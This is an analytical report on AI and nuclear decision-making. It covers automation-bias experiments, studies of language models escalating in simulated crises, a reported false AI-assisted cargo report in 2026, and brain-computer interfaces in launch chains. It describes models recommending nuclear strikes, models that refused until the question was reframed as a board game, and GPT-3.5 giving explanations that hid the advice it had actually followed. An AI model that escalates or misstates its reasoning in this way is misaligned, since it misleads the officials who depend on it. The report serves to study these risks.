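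He also gives reasons to expect a larger effect. Officials would be under more stress and have more to do. A real system might analyse thousands of indicators, too many for anyone to read and notice that they looked calm. And officials might have used the system for months or years without seeing it fail, whereas participants in the experiment had four practice rounds. The last reason has the best support, because earlier research found more automation bias with aids that were constantly accurate.

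The participants also decided alone and could not consult another source, whereas real warning teams can check the sensors directly, as they did in 1979. That check offers less protection if the teams now read the same AI assessment instead of the raw data.

All participants had the same time limit, so the experiment does not show whether more time would have reduced the errors. The scenario also involved a pre-emptive strike on a country that had not launched anything. A president told that missiles were already in the air would feel more pressure to act, but radar might soon show whether the warning was real.

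### Training people by letting them see a failure

The most useful finding for training is that the group whose AI had failed once had a launch rate 22 percentage points lower than the group whose AI had always been right, with a rough interval of 5 to 40 points. Burga concludes that the failure "effectively inoculated" participants against automation bias, although he calls the evidence tentative.

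It probably did help, but the finding that these people launched no more often than people without AI is uncertain. The difference was 0.3 percentage points, with an interval from about 13 points lower to 13 points higher. An effect at the top of that range would more than double the launch rate.

The failure was also very similar to the test. Both were false alarms in a crisis with calm indicators, and participants saw both in the same session. An officer might see one failure in training and face a different one two years later, such as an AI that misses an attack or is fed false data by an enemy. The experiment does not show how long the lesson lasts or whether it carries over to other kinds of error.

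The experiment also doesn't show that the training produced calibrated trust. The AI's advice in the final crisis was wrong, so people who had learned to ignore the AI entirely got the right answer. Horowitz and Kahn cite research finding that people distrust an AI more after it has failed, even if it is usually very reliable. In missile warning, that could lead an officer to dismiss a true alarm. A better experiment would add a crisis in which the AI correctly detected an attack that was hard to see in the indicators. If people who had seen the failure ignored that warning too, the training would have replaced automation bias with algorithm aversion.

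Even so, the idea would cost little to try and fits Skitka's finding that explaining automation bias to crews reduced their commission errors. Commanders could include several kinds of convincing AI failures in ordinary drills, along with surprising warnings that turn out to be correct. They would have to isolate the drills from live systems to avoid repeating the 1979 false alarm.

### How GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responded in 2024

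Burga manipulated the AI's advice himself, so the human experiment shows how people respond to a bad recommendation, not how often a real model would make one. He also gave the survey to the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times for each of the three conditions.

Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 launched in the final crisis without AI advice. When advised by an AI that had been right four times, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times out of ten. Both models rated three of the five crises as riskier than people did. OpenAI has since replaced both models several times, so these rates are for outdated models.

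The experiment still illustrates a problem with using one AI to check another. If the second system is given the first one's conclusion, it may repeat that conclusion, and an official would then see two systems that appear to agree. Burga recommends running the systems in parallel without sharing outputs, and training them differently so that they are less likely to fail in the same way.

### Newer models in simulated crises

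A government might ask an AI for advice on much narrower questions than whether to strike. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, imagines a president using AI during a nuclear war to identify which targets matter less or are already destroyed. Researchers have mostly tested the broader question of how far a model would escalate.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the test that drew the most attention, a tournament of 21 simulated crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each side forecast the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

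| Model | Games in which it used at least tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% (one game, by choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% (two games, both by simulated accident) |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing.

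GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadline was the last turn of the game, after which a losing side could not recover. It did not limit the model's reasoning time, so the result does not show that time pressure makes models more aggressive. Payne also notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

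The rules favoured escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the simulation had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that these accidents never made an action milder, and that two of the three all-out wars resulted from them. It counts 46 accidents in the 21 games. It also notes that even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11% of its actions, whereas nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. The share of games is more relevant, because one nuclear strike in a long crisis is enough for a catastrophe.

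Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object that games between language models are evidence about the models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. They suggest that models escalate partly because they learn from a literature full of threats and resolve, with much less about how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments' public statements also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on enemies believing them. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing what a model learns from.

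Their objection is weaker when the question is what an AI adviser would recommend, because the answer depends on the model's behaviour. Payne told Axios that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions, though nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos.

### Small changes that alter the advice

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The study presented the decision as a board game move because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. The prompt told the model that the country's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics.

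In one scenario, the country was certain to win without a nuclear strike. Four models, including GPT-5.2, still launched one in all 30 English runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of them and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Sonnet never launched when the prompt was in Japanese.

Telling the model which language to reason in made just as much difference. When Touchent told Sonnet to reason only in English, its launch rate in the same scenario rose from 40% to 93%. When he kept the English prompt but told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, which would fit the moral language in the model's Japanese reasoning, but he could not inspect the training data. An official would have no reason to suspect that such an instruction could change the advice so much.

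The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much more restraint. It gave eight models 76 written crises and asked them to recommend one of five actions for each: no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8–22% of answers, depending on the model.

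The researchers put different countries in the same crises. On average, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. The difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines, which some of the models' explanations mentioned, rather than bias. The study had no expert answers to compare with the models' answers.

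GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and its results show how much depends on the task.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power against an armed rival over many turns | At least once in 64% of games |
| Touchent | Advise on striking a defenceless opponent in a board game | All English runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five responses to a written crisis | Under 2% of answers |

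No single figure therefore describes how likely a model is to recommend a nuclear strike. A government would have to test the exact system it planned to use, including its instructions and data. It would also need a different kind of test for early warning, because all three studies dealt with what a country should do in a crisis, while a warning officer first needs to know whether an attack is happening.

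### How a model's tendencies would reach the person it advises

Because of automation bias, people would correct too little for a model's tendency to escalate, so some of that tendency would carry over into their own decisions. The harm depends on how often the model gives bad advice, how often people follow it, and what they would have done without it.

By Burga's figures, people in a calm crisis launched 8.8% of the time without AI and 31.4% of the time when a trusted AI wrongly told them to. As a rough illustration, suppose the AI gives that wrong advice in a share *r* of calm crises and otherwise advises restraint, and that people launch at a rate *q* when it advises restraint. The overall launch rate is then 31.4% × *r* + *q* × (1 − *r*).

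| Share of calm crises in which the AI wrongly advises a strike | Launch rate if advice to hold back has no effect | Launch rate if advice to hold back prevents every launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.3% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 13.3% | 6.3% |
| 40% | 17.8% | 12.6% |

With no AI, the launch rate is 8.8%. If advice to hold back had no effect, any wrong recommendation to strike would raise that rate. If advice to hold back prevented every launch, the AI would reduce launches overall unless it wrongly advised a strike in more than about 28% of calm crises. Deference to the AI makes a bad recommendation dangerous, but it could also make a cautious adviser valuable. The experiment cannot show which column is closer to the truth, because nobody received correct, reassuring advice in the final crisis.

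These launch rates are far too high for real officials, and the calculation treats trust as fixed. Users would soon stop trusting an AI that often gave absurd advice, as they apparently did with the one that failed in training. A bad recommendation would be more persuasive from an AI that gave one only once in a thousand crises, because its users would still trust it.

An official who would reject a model's advice to use nuclear weapons might still accept its advice to threaten their use. The models in the largest study recommended such threats far more often than nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues warn that tools that suggest nuclear threats so readily could help make such threats seem normal. If several offices used the same model, a president could also hear the same recommendation from several advisers who seemed to have reached it independently.

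Asking for the model's reasons might not reveal that it had followed the trusted AI's advice. GPT-3.5 launched on that advice nine times in the final crisis. In five of those cases, its explanation omitted the advice and instead described the warning data as dangerous. An official reading that explanation would have concluded that the evidence supported a strike.

Asking the same question several times would reveal some unreliable advice. In the benchmark, all five runs agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see this disagreement. But repetition cannot expose a model that is consistently wrong. The most consistent of the eight models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

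## The false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and officers decided how to respond. Unlike the language models in the crisis simulations, the chatbot apparently did not recommend any action.

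### From a cargo list to a boarding party

The analyst worked for a special operations command and had intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of what it carried. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relays CNN's account of what happened next. The analyst asked a chatbot about this intelligence. The chatbot reportedly used public information and classified signals intelligence (from intercepted communications and other electronic signals) to work out what the ship was carrying. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up the answer in the usual format of an intelligence report, which went to other parts of the military.

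Commanders began planning to intercept the ship. Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report, learned that the analyst had used AI, and found that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. They called the operation off.

All of this comes from people CNN did not name, and some parts have more support than others. An extract from the story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) gives these counts:

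| Claim | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | One of those two, and another source |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

Four sources support the basic story well, but they may not be independent. If they all learned of the episode from the same briefing, they would repeat any mistake in it, much as several command centres displayed the same false attack in 1979.

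Some retellings add details that CNN's story does not support. Novak (2026), in *'Almost Started a War'*, writes that the chatbot described the parts as bound for Iran's nuclear programme. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a news agency report, notes that CNN did not specify the ship's destination. Iran is a natural guess during a war with that country. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says an analyst discovered the error, but in CNN's text, officials discovered it while examining the analyst's work.

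Nobody has publicly explained why those officials looked again. If the military always rechecks intelligence before a boarding, a safeguard worked, although very late. If one officer happened to have doubts, the outcome depended on luck.

### What the government has said

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. The news agency got no immediate reply from US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the region.

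Within days, three Democratic senators asked Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to give inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, unrestricted access to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) identifies the senators as Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, who hold leading positions on the committees that oversee intelligence, the armed forces and defence spending. Their letter names Special Operations Command Pacific as the source of the intelligence. It cites "a public report" and refers to a "potential AI-hallucination", a false statement made up by an AI. The senators may know more than they wrote, but the letter does not confirm CNN's story.

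The letter also mentions the strike on the school in Minab, where an AI targeting platform had reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. However, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human error. Both explanations could be partly right, since people have to keep a system's data up to date. Novak reports that one of CNN's sources called the ship error part of a trend. Two cases, one of them disputed, are not enough to tell how common such errors are.

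Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, notes that CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. If it was commercial, the analyst may have put secret material into a public tool. If it was a government system, the military had supplied the tool that made the mistake. The difference may matter less for accuracy. Brittiney V (2026), in *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification*, a blog post hostile to AI targeting, quotes a former senior official who told CNN that the internal tools "are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

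The cause of the error is unknown too. The chatbot might have invented a fact, misread an ambiguous item on the manifest, or confused this ship with another. Each would need a different remedy. A better model might invent fewer facts, but it could not identify the contents of a crate listed only as "machine parts".

### How the chatbot's role became invisible

The analyst knew that a chatbot had written the answer, and could see the question, rephrase it, and compare the reply with the documents supplied. People who received the finished report apparently did not know this and could not make the same checks, because it looked like any other intelligence report. They could reasonably have assumed that a trained analyst had weighed the evidence and perhaps that a supervisor had reviewed the report.

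Mixing public records with secret intelligence would have made the report more convincing and harder to check. Suppose a manifest lists industrial valves and a caller in an intercepted conversation mentions a company under sanctions. A chatbot might conclude that the valves are for a nuclear programme, although neither source contains that claim. A reader would see one claim that both kinds of source seemed to support. Many readers would also lack permission to see the intercept, so they could not discover that the callers never mentioned the valves.

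The officers who planned the interception were therefore relying on a chatbot, apparently without knowing it. The training that reduced errors in Skitka's cockpit experiment could not have helped them much, because it taught people to check an aid they knew they were using. The officers had no particular reason to treat this report differently from hundreds of others.

When a report's origin is hidden, readers cannot adjust their trust to how reliable that source is. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that analysts check nine out of ten cargo reports, and those are right 95% of the time. The tenth is an unchecked chatbot answer, and such answers are right 60% of the time. A reader who cannot tell them apart should expect any given report to be right 91.5% of the time (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60%), which is far too high for the chatbot's reports and slightly too low for the others.

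If half the reports came from unchecked chatbot answers, the average would fall to 77.5%. Readers who noticed the drop would doubt the checked reports too, and might dismiss a true one. Hidden AI use can therefore lead readers to trust unchecked reports too much and checked reports too little, even if they judge perfectly well from what they can see.

Officers might have checked the cargo claim sooner if it had been labelled as coming from an AI. The Israeli personnel in the targeting experiment were warier of information from an AI than from a human officer, and the West Point cadets paid attention to whether an adviser had been tested. But more detail removed the Israelis' wariness, and a formal intelligence report can contain plenty of persuasive detail.

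A label that said only "AI-assisted" would also soon stop being informative. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, reported that by June 2026, 1.5 million Pentagon workers were using GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and officials were encouraging its use for reports to Congress. If most documents carry the same label, an officer cannot tell whether the AI corrected the spelling or identified the cargo. A useful label would mark which claims came from a model and give the evidence for each. CNN reported that the military and intelligence agencies had no single standard even for verifying AI-generated information, and that organisations used different tools and safety procedures.

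Once a report is in circulation, a second analyst could ask a different chatbot about the same ship, and that chatbot could find the report and repeat its conclusion. A commander would then have two reports that seemed to confirm each other. Nothing public suggests that this happened in 2026, but it is an old danger in intelligence work, and AI tools that search large stores of documents could make it more common.

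### Was it automation bias?

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that the episode "would appear to be a textbook example" of automation bias. This diagnosis is uncertain because, as he acknowledges, CNN's story does not show exactly how the analyst reached the conclusion or how the error was discovered.

On CNN's account, the analyst made a commission error. Whether it was also automation bias depends on what other evidence the analyst had, and the known facts fit several different stories:

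- The manifest plainly listed something harmless, and the analyst passed on the chatbot's answer without reading the manifest properly. This would be a clear case of automation bias.
- The manifest was ambiguous, the chatbot had been reliable on similar questions, and the analyst had no quick way to check. The analyst would still have been wrong to present the answer as established, but trusting it somewhat might have been reasonable.
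- The analyst already suspected the ship and asked a leading question. The original mistake would then be a human one, and the chatbot would have made it look better founded.

Research on chatbots makes the first and third stories plausible, though it doesn't show what this analyst did. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes Wharton research that found people using language models spend less and less time checking the results and follow the AI even when they know it is wrong. It also cites a Princeton paper in which a popular chatbot's usual way of talking made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

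The best evidence for automation bias is that officials found the mistake when they examined the report, so the information needed to expose it must have been available somewhere. But those officials may have had access to records that the analyst did not, or may have asked another agency. Over-reliance is still the most likely explanation, because the chatbot's answer apparently received less checking than such a serious claim required. An inspector general could settle the matter by comparing the chat log with the documents the analyst had at the time.

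Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and was once an Air Force intelligence officer, doubts that the failing is new. She told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their data or never asked where the data came from. With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment", and the analyst knows less about where it came from. Her view fits the known facts better than blaming only the machine or only the analyst. A careless analyst without a chatbot might have misread the same manifest, but would have had to write out an argument for the nuclear claim, and a reader could have noticed a gap in it.

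The people who received the report are a separate case because they trusted a machine's wrong claim while apparently thinking a person had made it. Psychologists have studied automation bias in people who know they are using an automated aid. Calling the whole chain automation bias would suggest the wrong remedy, since a warning to distrust machines does not help people who do not know a machine was involved.

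### How a false cargo report could raise nuclear risk

The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one person's judgement and may be too strong. In December 2025, US special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized Chinese-made parts that officials believed were meant for Iran's missile programme, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Brittiney V cites. They let the ship continue, and no war followed. A cargo ship's crew would be unlikely to fight off armed troops, and China would have had many options short of force.

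But the 2026 boarding could have been more provocative. American troops would have seized a Chinese ship over a nuclear accusation, during a war in the region, and found nothing. Chinese leaders might well have concluded that the accusation was a pretext. A shot fired during the boarding, or a Chinese warship nearby, could have turned a diplomatic dispute into a military one. A nuclear exchange would still have been unlikely, because several more things would have had to go wrong.

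Such a crisis would also affect how officers read a missile warning, since an alarm is much more likely to be real in a grave crisis than on a quiet day. They would have good reason to take the warning more seriously even if the crisis had begun with a mistake, because the other side would be reacting to a real boarding. An AI system's error about a ship's cargo could make a later false alarm far more dangerous, even though that system had no connection to the missile warning system.

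None of the safeguards around a launch order would have applied to the cargo report. The joint American and Chinese position that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons does not cover an analyst's question about a manifest. People were involved at every stage, and they had more than the few minutes a president would have under missile attack, because preparing aircraft and a boarding party takes much longer. The extra time prevented the boarding only because someone eventually used it to recheck the evidence.

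Shen Yi of Fudan University told Feng, of the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, that China and the United States need ways to keep technical failures from growing into security crises, and that they could do this without sharing algorithms or military models. The newspaper has an interest in presenting the United States as reckless, but the proposal is sensible. However, it would be hard to carry out. If American troops had boarded the ship, Washington might have had to persuade Beijing that a chatbot had made a mistake, and the best proof would have been a chat log that contained secret American intelligence.

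## Brain–computer interfaces in the launch chain: three scenarios

In the case of the Chinese ship, officers apparently did not know that a chatbot had written the report in front of them. Favaro and Schwarz worry about a more extreme version, in which an officer receives an AI's conclusion through a brain–computer interface and mistakes it for their own. They describe three places where a military might install such interfaces, and argue that each would raise the risk of a mistaken launch.

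In one scenario, the president's military advisers receive data through interfaces, and the senior commander also gets recommendations from an AI that works through many possible outcomes. In another, interfaces link the launch crews so that they can authenticate and carry out an order faster. In the third, an officer in Petrov's position has an interface in the head that sends the alarm directly to the brain, and other officers receive it the same way.

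Each scenario combines claims about speed, about trust and about whether people could tell their own judgement from the machine's.

| Scenario | Speed | Trust | Whose judgement it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers | Faster exchanges leave less time to calm the crisis | Advisers defer to the AI, so their own advice adds little | The commander cannot separate the AI's view from their own |
| Launch crews | Crews act before anyone catches an error | Crews carry out an order based on faulty data | Crews lose sight of where the machine's part ends |
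| Warning officer | The officer has no time to consider the context | The officer feels compelled to follow the system | The alarm feels like the officer's own conclusion |

How plausible these claims are depends partly on what an interface can do.

### Reading from the brain

The best implants now let some paralysed people hold conversations. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with paralysis and severely slurred speech caused by ALS. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speaking, and software turned his attempts to speak into text. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, kept a full-time job and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute.

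When he repeated sentences from a screen, the latest software got more than 99% of the words right. It was less accurate with everyday speech, getting 53% of his sentences completely right at the first attempt. He corrected another 13% and rated 26% as mostly correct. The remaining 8% were wrong. He marked strictly and often ran several sentences together, which lowered these scores.

This is a remarkable result for someone who can barely make himself understood by voice, but a healthy officer can talk at roughly 150 words a minute. The implant also decodes attempted speech, so the user still has to put a thought into words. Typing with an implant is slower still. Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* gives a top speed of 22 words a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong.

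Engineers also measure interfaces in bits per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Card's participant controlled a cursor at 2.9 bits per second. Much higher rates may be coming. In *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second*, Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2026) report that an implant made by Paradromics transferred more than 200 bits per second in a preclinical test, without a human user. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that the first person to receive the implant was using it to talk with her family in real time.

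A faster interface would make little difference to a missile warning. Suppose an interface had to transmit a warning officer's rating of the threat as no, medium or high confidence. If the three ratings are equally likely, each carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. Sending one would take about half a second at 2.9 bits per second and less than a hundredth of a second at 200. The faster interface would therefore save about half a second, but on Blair's timeline the warning teams spend about three minutes working out their assessment.

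### Writing to the brain

The Petrov scenario requires an interface that writes to the brain, and this technology is much less advanced. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review from August 2026, describes current speech implants as one-directional, because they send no stimulation back to the user.

Other devices stimulate the brain, but they send very simple messages. *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a study for the RAND Corporation (Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels, 2020), describes an implant that let people feel touch through a prosthetic hand and another that gave a user navigation information from a simulated aircraft. In another experiment, groups of three played a game like Tetris in which two players sent signals to the third player's brain.

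Signals like these could tell an officer that an alarm had sounded, as a buzzer does now. They could not put a report that 200 missiles are on their way into the officer's mind, let alone make the officer believe it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, has set one programme the goal of reading from a million neurons and writing to 100,000. But engineers would also have to know which pattern of neural activity represents a complex message. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), lists scientists' incomplete understanding of the brain among the main obstacles to advanced uses.

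### The advisers

Favaro and Schwarz imagine the president sending data to military advisers through an interface, but on a real call most of the information would go from the commander to the president. On Blair's timeline, the commander briefs the president for about a minute, which is enough time for 150 spoken words. At the speed of Card's participant, the same words would take more than two and a half minutes.

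An interface could speed up the slowest step, getting people onto the call, only if they were already wearing one. Card's participant needed about 20 minutes each day for his carers to connect and start the equipment, which is most of a missile's flight time. A fully implanted device might avoid that delay, but the president and the advisers would all need brain surgery in advance. If only the military advisers had interfaces, the defence secretary and other civilians could be left out of part of the discussion.

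The claim about trust has much better support, but it does not depend on a brain–computer interface. Participants in Burga's crisis experiment read an AI's advice as ordinary text, and they launched far more often when an AI they trusted wrongly recommended it. A president's advisers could make the same mistake while reading AI advice on a laptop.

An interface might make deference to AI worse. Kamienski, in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, describes research by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which people followed incorrect AI advice nearly 80% of the time. He fears that an AI linked to the brain would be even harder to resist, because its influence could feel like the user's own thinking. His worry is reasonable, but Shaw and Nave studied AI that was external to the user. To test his worry, researchers would have to give the same wrong advice to some people on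 a screen and to others through an interface, and compare how many followed it.

### The launch crews

Favaro and Schwarz write that five crew members must turn their keys at the same time to launch a land-based missile. But according to Blair, who served as a launch officer, two of a squadron's five two-officer crews are enough, so four people can do it. Favaro and Schwarz may have confused the number of crews with the number of people. They also say the process from decision to launch can take five minutes. That fits Blair's figure for the first missiles to leave their silos, but the last leave about five minutes later.

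Blair allows the crews two minutes to check the order and send the launch signal. A brain–computer interface could save at most those two minutes at this stage, and the same time could be saved without one. The order already arrives as an electronic message, and an ordinary computer can compare two codes almost instantly, so a government that wanted to eliminate the delay could automate the check. If it keeps the crews because it wants a human to act before a launch, linking their brains to the computer would defeat that purpose.

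The crews also have little judgement to lose, since they only compare codes. Favaro and Schwarz make a stronger point when they warn that a faster process would give people less chance to notice an error. The Soviet staff who recognised a false alert order in the mid-1970s might not have caught it if a network had carried it out within a second.

Linking both crews through the same interface network would also weaken the two-crew requirement, which protects against one crew launching by mistake or without orders. A single fault in the network could produce both votes.

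### The warning officer

Sending the alarm to Petrov's brain would not have informed Moscow any sooner, because the original alarm appears to have gone up the chain automatically. It would not necessarily have given him less time to think, either. The procedures for reporting an alarm set his deadline, and a quicker display shortens a deadline only if commanders then demand a quicker answer, though they might well do so after paying for the equipment.

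Petrov could examine his reasons for doubting the alarm, and his crew could check it against the picture from the satellite's sensors. A brain–computer interface or a screen that gave him only the conclusion "missile attack" would have deprived him of that picture.

Favaro and Schwarz also imagine the alarm reaching several officers' brains at once, which may be the most realistic danger in the scenario. If every officer felt certain for the same reason, their agreement would add no evidence, just as the matching screens added none in 1979.

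The paper's most distinctive claim is that Petrov might have been unable to tell the system's recommendation from his own judgement. Studies of simpler tasks provide some evidence on whether people can make this distinction.

### Whether users know what they did themselves

*The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* explains that psychologists use "sense of agency" to mean the experience of controlling one's own body and the outside world. A person using a brain–computer interface gets none of the usual sensations of movement, so they have less information for judging whether they caused something.

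*Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 15 people wearing scalp electrodes. Participants imagined clasping their left or right hand to move a cursor in that direction. In some trials the researchers delayed the cursor, reversed it or moved it at random. After each trial, participants said whether they felt they had controlled the cursor.

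| What the cursor did | Trials in which people felt in control |
|---|---|
| Followed the decoded brain signals without added delay | 84% |
| Followed them after 3.75 seconds | 58% |
| Moved in the opposite direction | 20–34%, depending on the delay |
| Moved at random | 39% |

The random cursor had no connection to anyone's brain, yet people felt in control of it more than a third of the time, with large differences between individuals. They relied on what they saw, and tended to think they had moved the cursor if it mostly went where they had been told to send it. How well their brain signals matched the instruction explained almost none of the remaining variation in their answers.

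*Mine Works Better* summarises other studies in which researchers faked some of an interface's successes. In one, adding 10% false successes raised people's average rating of their control over a robot from 3.1 to 4.6 out of 7.

People can also make the opposite mistake and doubt that an action was their own. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, all seven users of a headset reported only partial or low control, and one said, "I'm just not sure if sometimes the computer didn't do it." Kamienski reports that some patients with deep-brain electrodes have described feeling "like a machine".

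None of these experiments involved a nuclear decision or anything comparable. Most used scalp electrodes, which give a slow and noisy signal. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* includes a paralysed person with an implant, but the experiment tested whether that person felt in control of a hand movement. Misjudging who moved a cursor is a different error from misjudging who concluded that an attack was under way.

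Evans's participants usually noticed when the cursor went against their intention, and were most easily fooled when it did what they wanted. If judgements work the same way, an officer who already thought an alarm was false would probably recognise that a contrary verdict came from the machine. An officer who was expecting an attack might not notice that a confirming verdict came from the machine. An interface would then be most misleading in a serious crisis, when officers are most likely to expect an attack.

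### The case for an interface

Binnendijk and colleagues make the fullest case for military interfaces. They expect future soldiers to receive more data, make faster decisions and supervise more machines than they can manage with screens and radios. An AI could sort the data and send the result to the relevant part of the brain. They argue that an interface may be the only way to keep people involved in decisions if combat between machines becomes too fast for people to follow.

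They tested part of this in a one-day game in July 2018, in which military and technical experts chose tools for clearing a building and responding to an ambush, but no one played a missile warning officer. Players found uses for every kind of interface offered, and especially liked those that helped people and machines make decisions together. But they assumed that the devices worked, and stressed that the benefits would depend on reliability in combat.

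The argument about keeping pace is much weaker for missile warning than for a fight between drone swarms. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour however fast the computers are, and a person can follow that on a screen. The argument about overload is stronger, since an officer may have to compare several sensors and intelligence reports within minutes. But in this proposal the AI reduces the load by sorting the data, which it could also do for a screen. The AI could also hide disagreements between the sensors, as can any system that fuses evidence.

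An interface might instead keep the evidence separate. An officer could feel one sensation when the satellites detect a missile and another when the radars do, and would notice if the second never came. The experiment with navigation signals suggests that people can learn to interpret artificial sensations. But a vibrating armband could probably provide two sensations without surgery.

Afina (2019), in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology*, argues that data from an AI-linked interface could also help someone verify information in time, where relying on a gut feeling alone would be risky. She insists that the user must be able to override the AI, for example by rejecting the response it suggests to an alert about incoming missiles. This safeguard works only if users can tell the AI's suggestions from their own thoughts, which the officer could not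 do if Favaro and Schwarz are right about the Petrov scenario.

An interface could detect a user's doubt. Binnendijk and colleagues mention research that used a person's brain signals, recorded from outside the skull, to correct a robot's mistakes. A warning system might similarly detect that an officer felt something was wrong and display the raw sensor data. This could help a junior officer who was afraid to speak up.

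However, recognising that a robot has made a mistake is much easier than judging whether a missile warning is false. The system would also have to distinguish doubt from fear, which most officers would presumably feel in a real attack. Commanders might come to treat the absence of a doubt signal as proof that the officer was confident, a new kind of omission error. Detecting doubt also does not ensure that anyone acts on it. On Vincennes, the captain fired even after hearing an officer say that the aircraft might be a commercial flight.

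Favaro and Schwarz accept that interfaces could give people useful access to information, provided the interfaces do not displace human judgement. They are more hopeful about body sensors, which they think could prevent accidents by showing when operators need rest.

### Another route for false data

An interface adds a device between the sensors and the person, and an enemy could attack that device. Mantellassi and Madziwa describe research showing that attackers could steal data from a networked interface or feed it false signals. They avoid the term "brain hacking" because the attacker breaks into a connected device, not the brain.

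If an interface only reads brain signals, an attacker could inject false ones to make it report that an officer was confident when they were not, or select the wrong option. If it also writes to the brain, an attacker could send the officer false information. *Neurowarfare's Threat to Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, an HSToday article by the intelligence researcher John Patrissi, warns that signal injection could force people to act against their will. The article cites an experiment in which, according to the paper's title, researchers used radio waves to inject false brain waves and take control of an interface. That does not show that an attacker could control the user.

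Jamming would be simpler. Binnendijk and colleagues point out that interfaces depend on detecting very weak electrical signals, which an enemy might drown out. A shielded helmet could help but would be heavier and might restrict the wearer's view. They also warn that officers who come to rely on an interface may be unable to work without it, and recommend keeping ordinary radios as a backup. A warning centre would also need separate sensor displays and telephones as backups, and regular practice in using them.

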